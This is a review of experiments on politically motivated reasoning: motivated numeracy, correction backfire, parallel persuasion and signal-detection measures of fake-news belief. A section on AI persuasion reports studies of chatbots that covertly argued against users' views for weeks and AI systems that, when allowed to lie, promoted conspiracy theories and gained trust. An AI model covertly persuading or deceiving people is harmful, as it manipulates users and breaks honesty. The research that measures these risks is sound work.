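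Kahan's explanation is that everyone has the same reasons to agree with their group, but more skilled people are better at finding evidence for its beliefs. Taber and Lodge gave a similar account of why politically knowledgeable people polarized.

A survey cannot test this explanation, because people who score well on science questions differ from others in many ways. They may follow the news more closely, know their party's positions better, and have friends who do too. They may also read more of their own side's news, which can move the two sides' views further apart even if people judge each article fairly. To test whether skill itself makes people more biased, researchers must give skilled and unskilled people the same new data and see who misreads it.

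### The skin-cream table

The usual test is a table of four numbers, here describing patients with a rash.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the new skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants have to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. The correct answer comes from comparing rates. Of the 298 users, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 (83.6%) of the 128 non-users, so users were more likely to get worse. Two shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to compare the number of users who got better with the number who got worse (223 against 75), which leaves out what happens without the cream. The other is to compare the number of users who got better with the number of non-users who did (223 against 107), which doesn't account for there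 being more than twice as many users as non-users.

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave this problem to 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013 and published the final version of their paper, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, in 2017. Each participant also took a nine-question numeracy test and saw one of four versions of the table, chosen at random. Two versions were about the cream. The other two used the same numbers to compare cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, and the columns counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. Within each pair, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same numbers supported opposite conclusions.

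This design switches the study's outcome between participants, but the question has a correct answer. Someone may have good reason to doubt a study whose result surprises her, but her opinion of gun laws cannot change what percentage 223 is of 298. A wrong answer is therefore harder to defend than a low rating of a study's quality. It may still be defensible if a participant answered a question about the world instead of one about the table. Chance alone would produce a difference in rates this large about one time in twenty, so a person who did the arithmetic correctly could still reasonably keep her earlier belief.

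Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. On the skin-cream versions, 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy (at least seven questions right) found the correct answer, while most people with low or middling scores did not. On the gun versions, the top tenth's success rate was 57%.

The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people who answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who answered seven. Among low scorers, partisans whose side the gun table favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among high scorers, the gap was 45 points. The skin-cream table produced no meaningful gap between the parties at either level.

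Almost all of the extra gap came from tables whose answer fit the reader's politics. When the data showed that the ban raised crime, a high-scoring conservative Republican was 21 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than a low-scoring one. When the data showed that the ban lowered crime, the advantage was only 3 points. Among liberal Democrats, the high scorers' advantage was 32 points when the data showed that the ban lowered crime and 11 points when the data showed that it raised crime.

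Kahan and colleagues explain this with an idea now known as "motivated numeracy". They propose that people who get the answer they want from a shortcut stop there, however good they are with numbers. If the shortcut gives an unwelcome answer, they look again, but only numerate people are likely to discover that the rates support the opposite conclusion.

The same pattern could arise without people wanting a particular answer if they recheck only the answers that surprise them, because rechecking still helps only those who can do the arithmetic. One of the paper's unexpected results suggests that expectations had a large effect. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban raising crime than when they showed it lowering crime. The researchers suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected such a ban to fail.

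The finding was also less certain than its fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so anything from 4 to 36 points would fit the data. Numeracy made a difference mainly near the top of the scale, where the groups were small. The top tenth of the 1,111 participants is about 111 people, or roughly 14 for each combination of the four versions and two political sides.

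### Early replications and Kahan's reply

Ballarini and Sloman reported one of the first failures to replicate the result in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017). Their participants showed partisan bias, but numerate participants did not show more of it. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reproduces the emails in which Kahan objected that the study's 55 participants were too few and varied too little in politics and numeracy to test his claim. Sloman agreed that he and Ballarini could have used more people and more conservatives. But he stood by their findings because each participant had solved more problems than Kahan's had, and because the pattern was the opposite of what they had expected.

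Kahan was right about the sample of 55 people. Extra problems measure each person more precisely, but the hypothesis is about differences between people. If the 55 had resembled the original sample, only five or six would have been in the top tenth for numeracy, and hardly any of those would have been conservative.

Kahan and Ellen Peters, a co-author of the original paper, published a reply in 2017. They argued that a fair test needs a large, representative sample of Americans, and that failures to replicate the result might come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit. They also repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and got the same result. Nurse and Grant, an independent team, then reported the effect in a study of 504 Australians that used climate change as the topic.

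Other large studies did not find that numeracy generally worsens partisan bias. Lind and colleagues asked 1,015 people in Sweden to read a table about refugees and crime. About 69% answered correctly when the answer suited their outlook and about 51% when it did not, but numeracy did not widen the gap. Persson and colleagues recruited 3,000 people for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and found that numeracy did not generally increase the effect of ideology, although reviewers of this research class their results as mixed.

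Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 people, most of them British. Depending on the version, their table showed that a stricter border policy had either reduced or increased radicalization among immigrants. Participants' values influenced which version they read correctly, but this influence did not depend on numeracy, and the test for such a dependence was far from significant. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford them, so they might have missed a modest effect. They also had everyone research the topic online for ten minutes first, which may have changed how people read the table.

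Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", by which they mean the partisan gap, although they report that the gap was no larger among numerate people. Other authors use the phrase only for a larger gap among numerate people, so counting successes and failures from summaries is risky. Connor and colleagues list four earlier replications as successful, including American studies by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, while a later review of the evidence counts only the Australian study as an independent success.

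### A representative American sample

That later review appears in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The researchers designed their experiment to answer Kahan and Peters. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited from randomly chosen US households rather than from volunteers. Their sample was twice the size of the original sample. Before starting, they confirmed with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough.

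Each participant was randomly assigned one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on it and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read about a study that compared cities with and without a certain policy, and saw its results in a table with the original four numbers. As before, the conclusion the table supported was randomly assigned.

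People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer was congenial to their political identity (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were also more likely to answer correctly. The estimated effect of numeracy on accuracy was almost the same for congenial answers (0.111) and uncongenial ones (0.110), whereas motivated numeracy predicts that it should shrink or vanish for uncongenial answers. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of congeniality changes with numeracy, was 0.002 (P = 0.94). The results were much the same when the analysis allowed for a sharper effect at the top of the numeracy scale, and when it treated liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately.

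On gun control, the original topic, a congenial answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and by 2 points among people above it. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference could be chance (P = 0.089). Only the taxation results resembled the original pattern, and they were not significant either (P = 0.069).

The study's large, representative sample of the American public meets both parts of Kahan and Peters's objection. The study is a weaker test of gun control alone, since about 470 people saw that topic, against roughly 555 in the original, so one could still argue that the effect exists only for guns. But Kahan's theory covers any factual question that has become a sign of group membership, and the researchers had checked beforehand that all five topics strongly divided Democrats and Republicans. An effect confined to guns would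 also be odd, given that the gun results pointed in the opposite direction.

### Identity or prior belief

The partisan gap itself could come from what people expect to be true rather than what they want to be true. Stagnaro and colleagues examined this by controlling for each person's prior belief about the policy. A congenial answer still raised accuracy by 8.1 points, and an answer that matched the prior belief raised it by a further 6.1. This suggests that identity has an effect separate from prior belief. However, survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, and any part of a belief they miss can appear as an effect of identity.

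Expectations can strongly affect how people read data even when politics is not involved. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,500 Americans tables about the pandemic in the week before the 2020 presidential election. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough, a question on which the parties did not differ. When the data showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of participants read them correctly. When the same numbers showed the opposite, 9% did. If the parties had differed on this question, the 75-point gap would have looked like strong partisan bias.

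The other tables covered lockdowns, face masks, vaccine side effects and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. The researchers expected Democrats and Republicans to differ on these tables, but they did not, whichever conclusion the data supported. Numeracy did not change this. Maguire and colleagues conclude that people relied on their prior beliefs about each subject and did not think hard enough to be biased by politics.

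This explanation is incomplete, because surveys at the time showed that the parties disagreed about the dangers of the virus. If people answered from their beliefs, that disagreement should have produced a partisan gap too. Perhaps Democrats and Republicans differed over policy but expected much the same from a trial of masks. The null result for numeracy is also less informative than it looks. More numerate people were no better at reading the pandemic tables, although they do better in almost every other experiment of this kind. If hardly anyone was calculating, the study could not show how people who calculate handle unwelcome data.

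Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had already argued that experiments on this question fail to separate the effects of political identity from those of prior beliefs. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), they ran three studies of the usual kind and adjusted for participants' prior factual beliefs. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but its effect was no larger among better reasoners. Prior beliefs did seem to influence better reasoners more.

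In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave 1,000 American adults the original problem, about either guns or skin cream. Numeracy did not significantly widen the gap between the parties, but a further analysis found the data too weak to count as evidence against such an effect. Politics only weakly predicted what people in this sample expected of gun control (r = 0.24). When the researchers grouped people by expectation instead, the more numerate ones leaned more toward the answer they expected, and this was just as true for skin cream. Few people are likely to have a political identity to protect when judging skin cream, so Yu and Opfer suggest that motivated numeracy protects prior beliefs in general.

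That analysis was unplanned, and other parts of the data are strange. Participants read the skin-cream table correctly 61% of the time when it contradicted their expectation and only 37% of the time when it confirmed it, the reverse of what theories of bias would predict. More numerate people did worse in the versions where the correct answer was a decrease in rashes or crime. Some participants may have chosen answers without reading the data. Stagnaro and colleagues, with a better sample, found no sign that numerate people relied more on their prior beliefs (P = 0.80).

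### Comparing beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark

The table experiments measure whether people read data correctly, but not what they believe afterwards. In *Bayesian or Biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured beliefs directly. They asked Americans how likely politically charged claims were to be true, gave them messages that were informative but not always right, and then asked again. They also calculated the updated belief that Bayes' rule implied for each person, given that person's first answer.

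Suppose someone thinks a claim is 60% likely, then receives a message supporting it that has a two-in-three chance of being right. Her odds should double from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. If she says 70%, she has moved 5 points too little. A partisan who regularly moves too little after unwelcome messages and too far after welcome ones is biased, and her prior belief cannot explain the bias because the calculation already includes it.

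The researchers measured reasoning ability with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a puzzle of this type, a farmer has 15 sheep, all but 8 die, and the solver must work out how many are left. The tempting wrong answer is 7. In two studies, people who scored higher on the test came closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little evidence that they deviated from it more in their party's direction.

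The benchmark is open to Stanovich's objection that starting beliefs may themselves be biased, but it does test the central claim of motivated numeracy, that skilled people use new information more selectively. The results gave that claim little support. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* makes a related distinction between the size and direction of people's errors. More numerate participants made smaller errors, but their errors leaned toward their own attitudes about as much as other participants' errors leaned toward theirs.

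### Making the data easier to read

If partisans misread tables because the arithmetic is laborious, doing it for them should help, but it should make little difference if they are determined to defend their side. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this in two experiments with about 2,000 people in Britain. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Participants saw the same problem twice and got help the second time. The main analyses compared the highest and lowest scorers on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority along with conservative and traditional attitudes.

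In the first experiment, the help was a paragraph that explained how to calculate the percentages and gave the results. This improved accuracy overall but reduced the bias only slightly. The researchers think many people did not read the paragraph. In the second experiment, they printed the percentages in the table next to the counts.

| Correct answers in the second experiment | Congenial | Uncongenial |
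|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism, counts only | 64% | 31% |
| High authoritarianism, with percentages | 64% | 62% |
| Low authoritarianism, counts only | 66% | 47% |
| Low authoritarianism, with percentages | 87% | 74% |

Among high scorers, the gap almost disappeared because twice as many of them accepted the unwelcome answer. Low scorers improved on both versions but kept a gap of 13 points, which may be due to chance in groups of about 40 people. The experiment had no group that saw the problem twice without help, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice is less likely to explain why high scorers improved only on tables with an unwelcome answer.

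Gustafsson and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to simplify the problem, with easier numbers but no percentages, had left most of the bias in place. Yu and Opfer drew each row of the table as a line of fixed length and coloured in the shares of good and bad outcomes. Participants read 56% of these drawings correctly, compared with 43% of the tables. But the drawings improved accuracy no more for gun control than for skin cream, so they did not make people noticeably less partisan.

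The printed percentages fit Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as long as they can justify it. They fit equally well the idea that people fall back on their existing beliefs when working out the answer is too much trouble. Under either explanation, much of the bias in these experiments seems to depend on the data being hard to read.

### Whether the bias exists, and whether skill enlarges it

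The table below separates the two questions. It leaves out the study with 55 participants and the two American studies where it is unclear which finding they replicated.

| Study | Country | Participants | Political topic | More accurate when congenial? | Larger gap among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues, original | US | 1,111 | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | US | 1,596 | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
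| Nurse and Grant | Australia | 504 | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Lind and colleagues | Sweden | 1,015 | Refugees and crime | Yes | No |
| Connor and colleagues | Mostly UK | 746 | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Persson and colleagues | US | 3,000 | Gun control | Yes | Mixed |
| Maguire and colleagues | US | 1,500 | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | US | 2,355 | Five topics | Yes | No |
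| Yu and Opfer | US | 1,000 | Gun control | Yes | Not by party |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | UK | 974 and 1,004 | Muslim prayer rooms | Yes | No |

The partisan bias appears in several countries and on many topics, with COVID-19 as the exception, and it affects answers to questions that have an objectively correct answer. The best estimate of its size among the American public is about 9 points. The original experiment found 25 to 45 points, but it compared people with fairly strong political views. It is still uncertain how much of the bias comes from loyalty to a group and how much from ordinary expectations.

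Numeracy probably does not worsen partisan bias. The evidence that it does comes mainly from the original team, whose first estimate was imprecise, and from one Australian study. The study with the largest representative sample found no such effect, as did most of the other independent studies. Skilled reasoners may rely more on their prior beliefs, whatever their politics, but the results on this conflict.

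Skill did not remove the bias either. In the representative sample, numerate people read more tables correctly on both sides of each issue, but their accuracy improved as much as everyone else's when the correct answer suited their own side. Gustafsson and colleagues found that political content can reduce skilled people's accuracy more than other people's. In their first experiment, the most numerate participants got 89% of the skin-cream tables right and 68% of the prayer-room tables, while the least numerate did about equally badly on both. The skilled participants had more accuracy to lose, and they did not lean further toward their own side than others did.

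Kahan and colleagues concluded from their experiment that better science education could not be expected to end public conflict over risk. The later results are somewhat more encouraging because they give no reason to fear that teaching people to handle numbers will make them more partisan. They also undermine the best-known explanation for the 2012 survey's findings. If scientifically literate Americans are more divided over climate change, the cause is more likely to be what they have read, whom they trust or how well they know their party's position than a greater tendency to misread data.

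## Persuasion experiments with randomly assigned arguments

Someone who misreads a table in her party's favour may still change her mind when she hears a good argument. Persuasion experiments test this with the same design as *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Researchers randomly assign some people to receive an argument and compare their opinions with those of people who did not receive it, separately for people who initially agreed and disagreed with its conclusion.

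The invented figures below show possible results for an argument in favour of a tax on sugary drinks. They give average support for the tax on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Began in favour | Began against |
|---|---|---|
| Read no argument | 75 | 30 |
| Read the argument: parallel updating | 80 | 35 |
| Read the argument: no effect | 75 | 30 |
| Read the argument: backfire | 80 | 25 |

Only comparisons within a column show the argument's effect. In the second row, both groups moved 5 points toward the argument, but they are still 45 points apart and most opponents would still vote against the tax. A later poll would show as much disagreement as before, so a campaigner might wrongly conclude that nobody had listened. In the last row, the argument moved opponents away from its conclusion, and the gap grew to 55 points.

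### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reports the best-known evidence of backfire. Undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles that quoted a politician's misleading statement, and some students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected it. In the first experiment, the article quoted President George W. Bush warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Among the 97 students who were not conservative, 22% of those who read no correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 13% of those who read one. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% believed it without the correction and 64% with it.

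A correction of Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue also backfired. Among 60 conservatives, it increased agreement with the claim from 36% to 67%.

Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the media could not easily explain these results, because people who distrust a report should ignore it. That holds unless they think the source is systematically wrong. The tax experiment offers some evidence against that possibility, since attributing the article to Fox News rather than the *New York Times* made no difference. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the students argued against the correction so vigorously that they ended up with more arguments for their view in mind than they had before.

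The same paper contained reasons for caution. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment a few months later with simpler wording, the correction worked on conservatives. Another correction, about Bush's policy on stem cell research, failed to persuade liberals but did not backfire. The first experiment also included only 33 conservatives, so its result would have disappeared if a handful of them had answered differently.

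Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, including the kinds of polarized issues where they would most expect backfire. No correction reliably backfired. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported on an earlier version with 36 issues. In that version, only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler phrasing of it did not. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks, corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, beliefs did not detectably move in either direction.

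Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on an experiment that corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both Trump and his opponent. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and says journalists and other researchers had exaggerated the original finding.

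False beliefs can last even when corrections work, partly because the effects of corrections fade while politicians keep repeating the claims. The share of Americans who believed that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but fell back to its earlier level by 2012. Corrections also fail to reach many of the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. And some people accept a fact but interpret it to suit their side, for instance by changing whom they blame for it.

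### Small effects that fade

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that parallel updating is the normal response to facts and arguments. He draws on 23 survey experiments on subjects including immigration, free trade and drone strikes, some new and some by other researchers. None showed backfire. A newspaper opinion piece, a video or a short summary of research typically moves people by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remains.

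In one experiment, Coppock and his co-authors tested an article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, proposed replacing the US tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. The participants were 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals, including journalists, lawyers and political staff. The table shows how much the article raised support for a flat tax on a seven-point scale.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
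|---|---|---|
| Online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

All four groups moved toward the article's conclusion, although the smallest effect could be due to chance. But among the online workers, Republicans, who already liked the flat tax more, moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Coppock accepts that effects can differ in size between groups and defends only the weaker claim that groups do not move in opposite directions.

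The claim covers facts and arguments but not party endorsements, which usually push Republican and Democratic voters in opposite directions. Coppock also thinks that motivated reasoning theorists confuse disliking a message with rejecting it. The difference between the two would explain why experiments keep finding both lopsided ratings and parallel updating.

### Arguments made by AI

A chatbot can answer a particular reader's objections, unlike an opinion piece, which is the same for every reader. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether this would reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists often attribute such belief to a need for control or certainty. If people believe these theories because they want to, evidence should have little effect on them.

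The 2,190 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then chatted for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory. Others discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second. In a repeat of the experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. It had not faded after two months. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, though that estimate is imprecise.

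The smaller effect among these people fits the idea that attachment to a belief makes it harder to change, but they may also have had more evidence for the chatbot to answer. Either way, they still responded to evidence despite wanting to believe.

Later experiments compared chatbots with other persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had strong incentives to win. British participants discussed a policy by text with an AI system or a human, and the researchers compared their final views with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

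| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Of the participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. The AI systems' advantage came largely from the amount they wrote. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

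When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The conspiracy study found much more lasting change, but it followed people for only two months and dealt with beliefs about facts rather than opinions on policy.

AI may also be better at weakening opinions than strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to make people more or less sure of their political views. It reduced their confidence for up to 21 days but did not increase it. If people easily accepted congenial arguments and resisted uncongenial ones, we would expect the opposite. But in an earlier study by Robb Willer's team at Stanford, AI-written essays had their largest effects on people who already agreed with them. That study used essays rather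 than conversations, however, and measured support for policies rather than confidence.

People in these experiments agreed to have a conversation about a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. The covert group may have seen much less argument because the topic had to come up first,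 so the difference does not show that people resist hidden persuasion better. The result suggests that ordinary experiments overstate how much chatbots change political opinion in everyday use.

### Beliefs about the chatbot

People's trust in a human expert depends partly on whose side the expert seems to be on. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether the same is true of AI. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds in a short conversation.

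Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. Others read a stronger warning that added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, 28% less than without a warning. The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken view dropped from 34% to 22%. A general statement that AI systems can be biased made no detectable difference.

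The true reduction may be larger than 28%. The researchers chose people who had just expressed the mistaken view, and some of them would probably have expressed it less strongly the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the change in each group, persuasion fell from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

The stronger warning led people to write more and argue back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison think fits motivated reasoning best. But people who learn that a source may be slanted also have good reason to check its arguments more carefully. If party loyalty were the cause, the warning should have affected strong partisans most, but it did not, and Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. The experiment shows that an AI system is less persuasive when it appears partisan, but not whether people discounted its arguments more than the warning justified.

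People often seem to start with the impression that AI is neutral. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read the same message arguing against their position on a policy. People who thought AI had written the message were more open to it and more willing to share it than people who thought a person had written it. They thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

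In the studies Tomaino (2026) reports in *From People to Prompts*, a language model argued with people about questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. Tomaino's explanation is that many people see little point in arguing with a chatbot because they think it cannot really hold an opinion or change it.

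However, greater openness does not always increase persuasion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. Participants could not argue back against the written messages, so Tomaino's explanation would not apply.

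Telling people a chatbot's purpose reduces its persuasive effect more than the label does. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants learned before a conversation that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and saw its instructions. This reduced its estimated effect by at least 2 points on each of the 60 British policy issues in the study, while a label alone did little. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning also helped. It told people that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that the chatbot may therefore give selective information.

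### Movement and fairness

Persuasion experiments measure whether people change their beliefs, but not whether they change them as much as they should. Ruth and Carl, the hypothetical readers, put the probability that the death penalty deters murder at 0.80 and 0.20. A report that supports deterrence with a likelihood ratio of 2.85 should raise Ruth's probability by 12 percentage points and Carl's by 22. If an experiment found that both had risen by 12 points, their updating would look parallel, but Carl would have treated the report as if its ratio were only about 1.9.

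Most persuasion experiments cannot detect whether people give unwelcome arguments too little weight, because they measure how strongly people support a policy, and Bayes' rule does not specify how much one article should change that support. The studies in which Tappin, Pennycook and Rand calculated a Bayesian benchmark for each person are better suited to detecting it. The persuasion experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people ignore unwelcome arguments or regularly become more extreme when they hear them, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people give such arguments two-thirds of the weight they deserve.

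People can also move toward arguments that are false or poorly supported. Paul's article persuaded people even though, according to Coppock, it lacked strong evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the AI systems could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants also trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

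In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05).

True arguments had some advantages over false ones in the conspiracy experiments. Arguments against the theories caused more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. When the researchers told the AI system to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote conspiracies. This protection came from limiting what the AI system could say, not from listeners' ability to judge it. Each listener also faced a single AI system, with no opponent to point out its false claims as in a debate.

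## News-judgement studies that separate accuracy from partisan bias

Persuasion experiments measure how much people change their beliefs, but not whether the new beliefs are more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need claims they already know to be true or false, and since the 2016 US election many have used news headlines. Participants see a mix of true headlines, usually from mainstream outlets, and false ones that fact-checkers have debunked, and say whether each is true. Some headlines favor Democrats and others Republicans, so everyone judges both congenial and uncongenial ones.

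A person can believe a false headline because she has low truth discernment, meaning that she is poor at telling true claims from false ones. She can also be good at this and still believe the headline because of partisan acceptance bias, a greater readiness to call claims true when they suit her side, whether or not they are true.

### Discernment and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how well people detect faint signals in noise, provides separate measures of accuracy and partisan bias. It assumes that each headline seems plausible to the reader to some degree, and that true headlines seem more plausible on average, though many false ones seem more plausible than many true ones. The reader calls a headline true if its plausibility passes a threshold.

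Suppose H is the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and F is the share of false headlines that she calls true. Her discernment (d′) and threshold (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive for someone who leans toward calling headlines false and negative for someone who leans toward calling them true.

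The table gives the results of an imaginary reader.

| | Congenial headlines | Uncongenial headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true (H) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| False headlines called true (F) | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct answers | 67% | 67% |

This reader is equally discerning on both sides, judging two-thirds of the headlines correctly on each. But her thresholds differ by a full unit, which is a strong partisan acceptance bias. She believes half of the false headlines that suit her and rejects half of the true ones that don't. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, add a third quantity, a person's general readiness to call things true. This reader has no general leaning towards calling headlines true or false, because her two thresholds average zero.

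Subtracting F from H is simpler, and gives 34 percentage points in both columns, but it can make a lenient reader seem worse at telling true headlines from false ones than she is. A reader who accepts 98% of true headlines and 84% of false ones also has a d′ of about 1, even though the difference between her two shares is only 14 points.

### "Lazy, not biased"

*Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) reports two studies in which 3,446 American online workers rated the accuracy of headlines on a four-point scale and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The invented headlines included one claiming that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night and another claiming that a federal court had granted authority to remove Donald Trump.

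Pennycook and Rand tested Kahan's idea, which also underlies motivated numeracy, that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their side. If he is right, reflective people should be more inclined than others to believe false headlines that favour their side. But Clinton supporters who did better on the reflection puzzles gave lower ratings to false headlines that favoured Democrats (r = −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second). Among Trump supporters judging false headlines that favoured Republicans, the correlation was weaker, at −0.08 and −0.14, and only the second was statistically significant. Reflective people were also better at telling true headlines from false ones overall (r = 0.27 and 0.22).

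Both studies also found slightly better discernment for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones. Pennycook and Rand took this as further evidence against motivated reasoning and concluded that people fall for fake news more because they are lazy than because they are biased.

This last step would miss the imaginary reader's bias, because her discernment is the same for both kinds of headline. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, therefore reanalysed the data from both studies and also calculated thresholds. They confirmed that reflective people were more discerning. But participants also had a clearly lower threshold for congenial headlines, and this bias was about as large among reflective people as among others (p = 0.61 for the difference). Laziness and bias can each lead people to believe false news.

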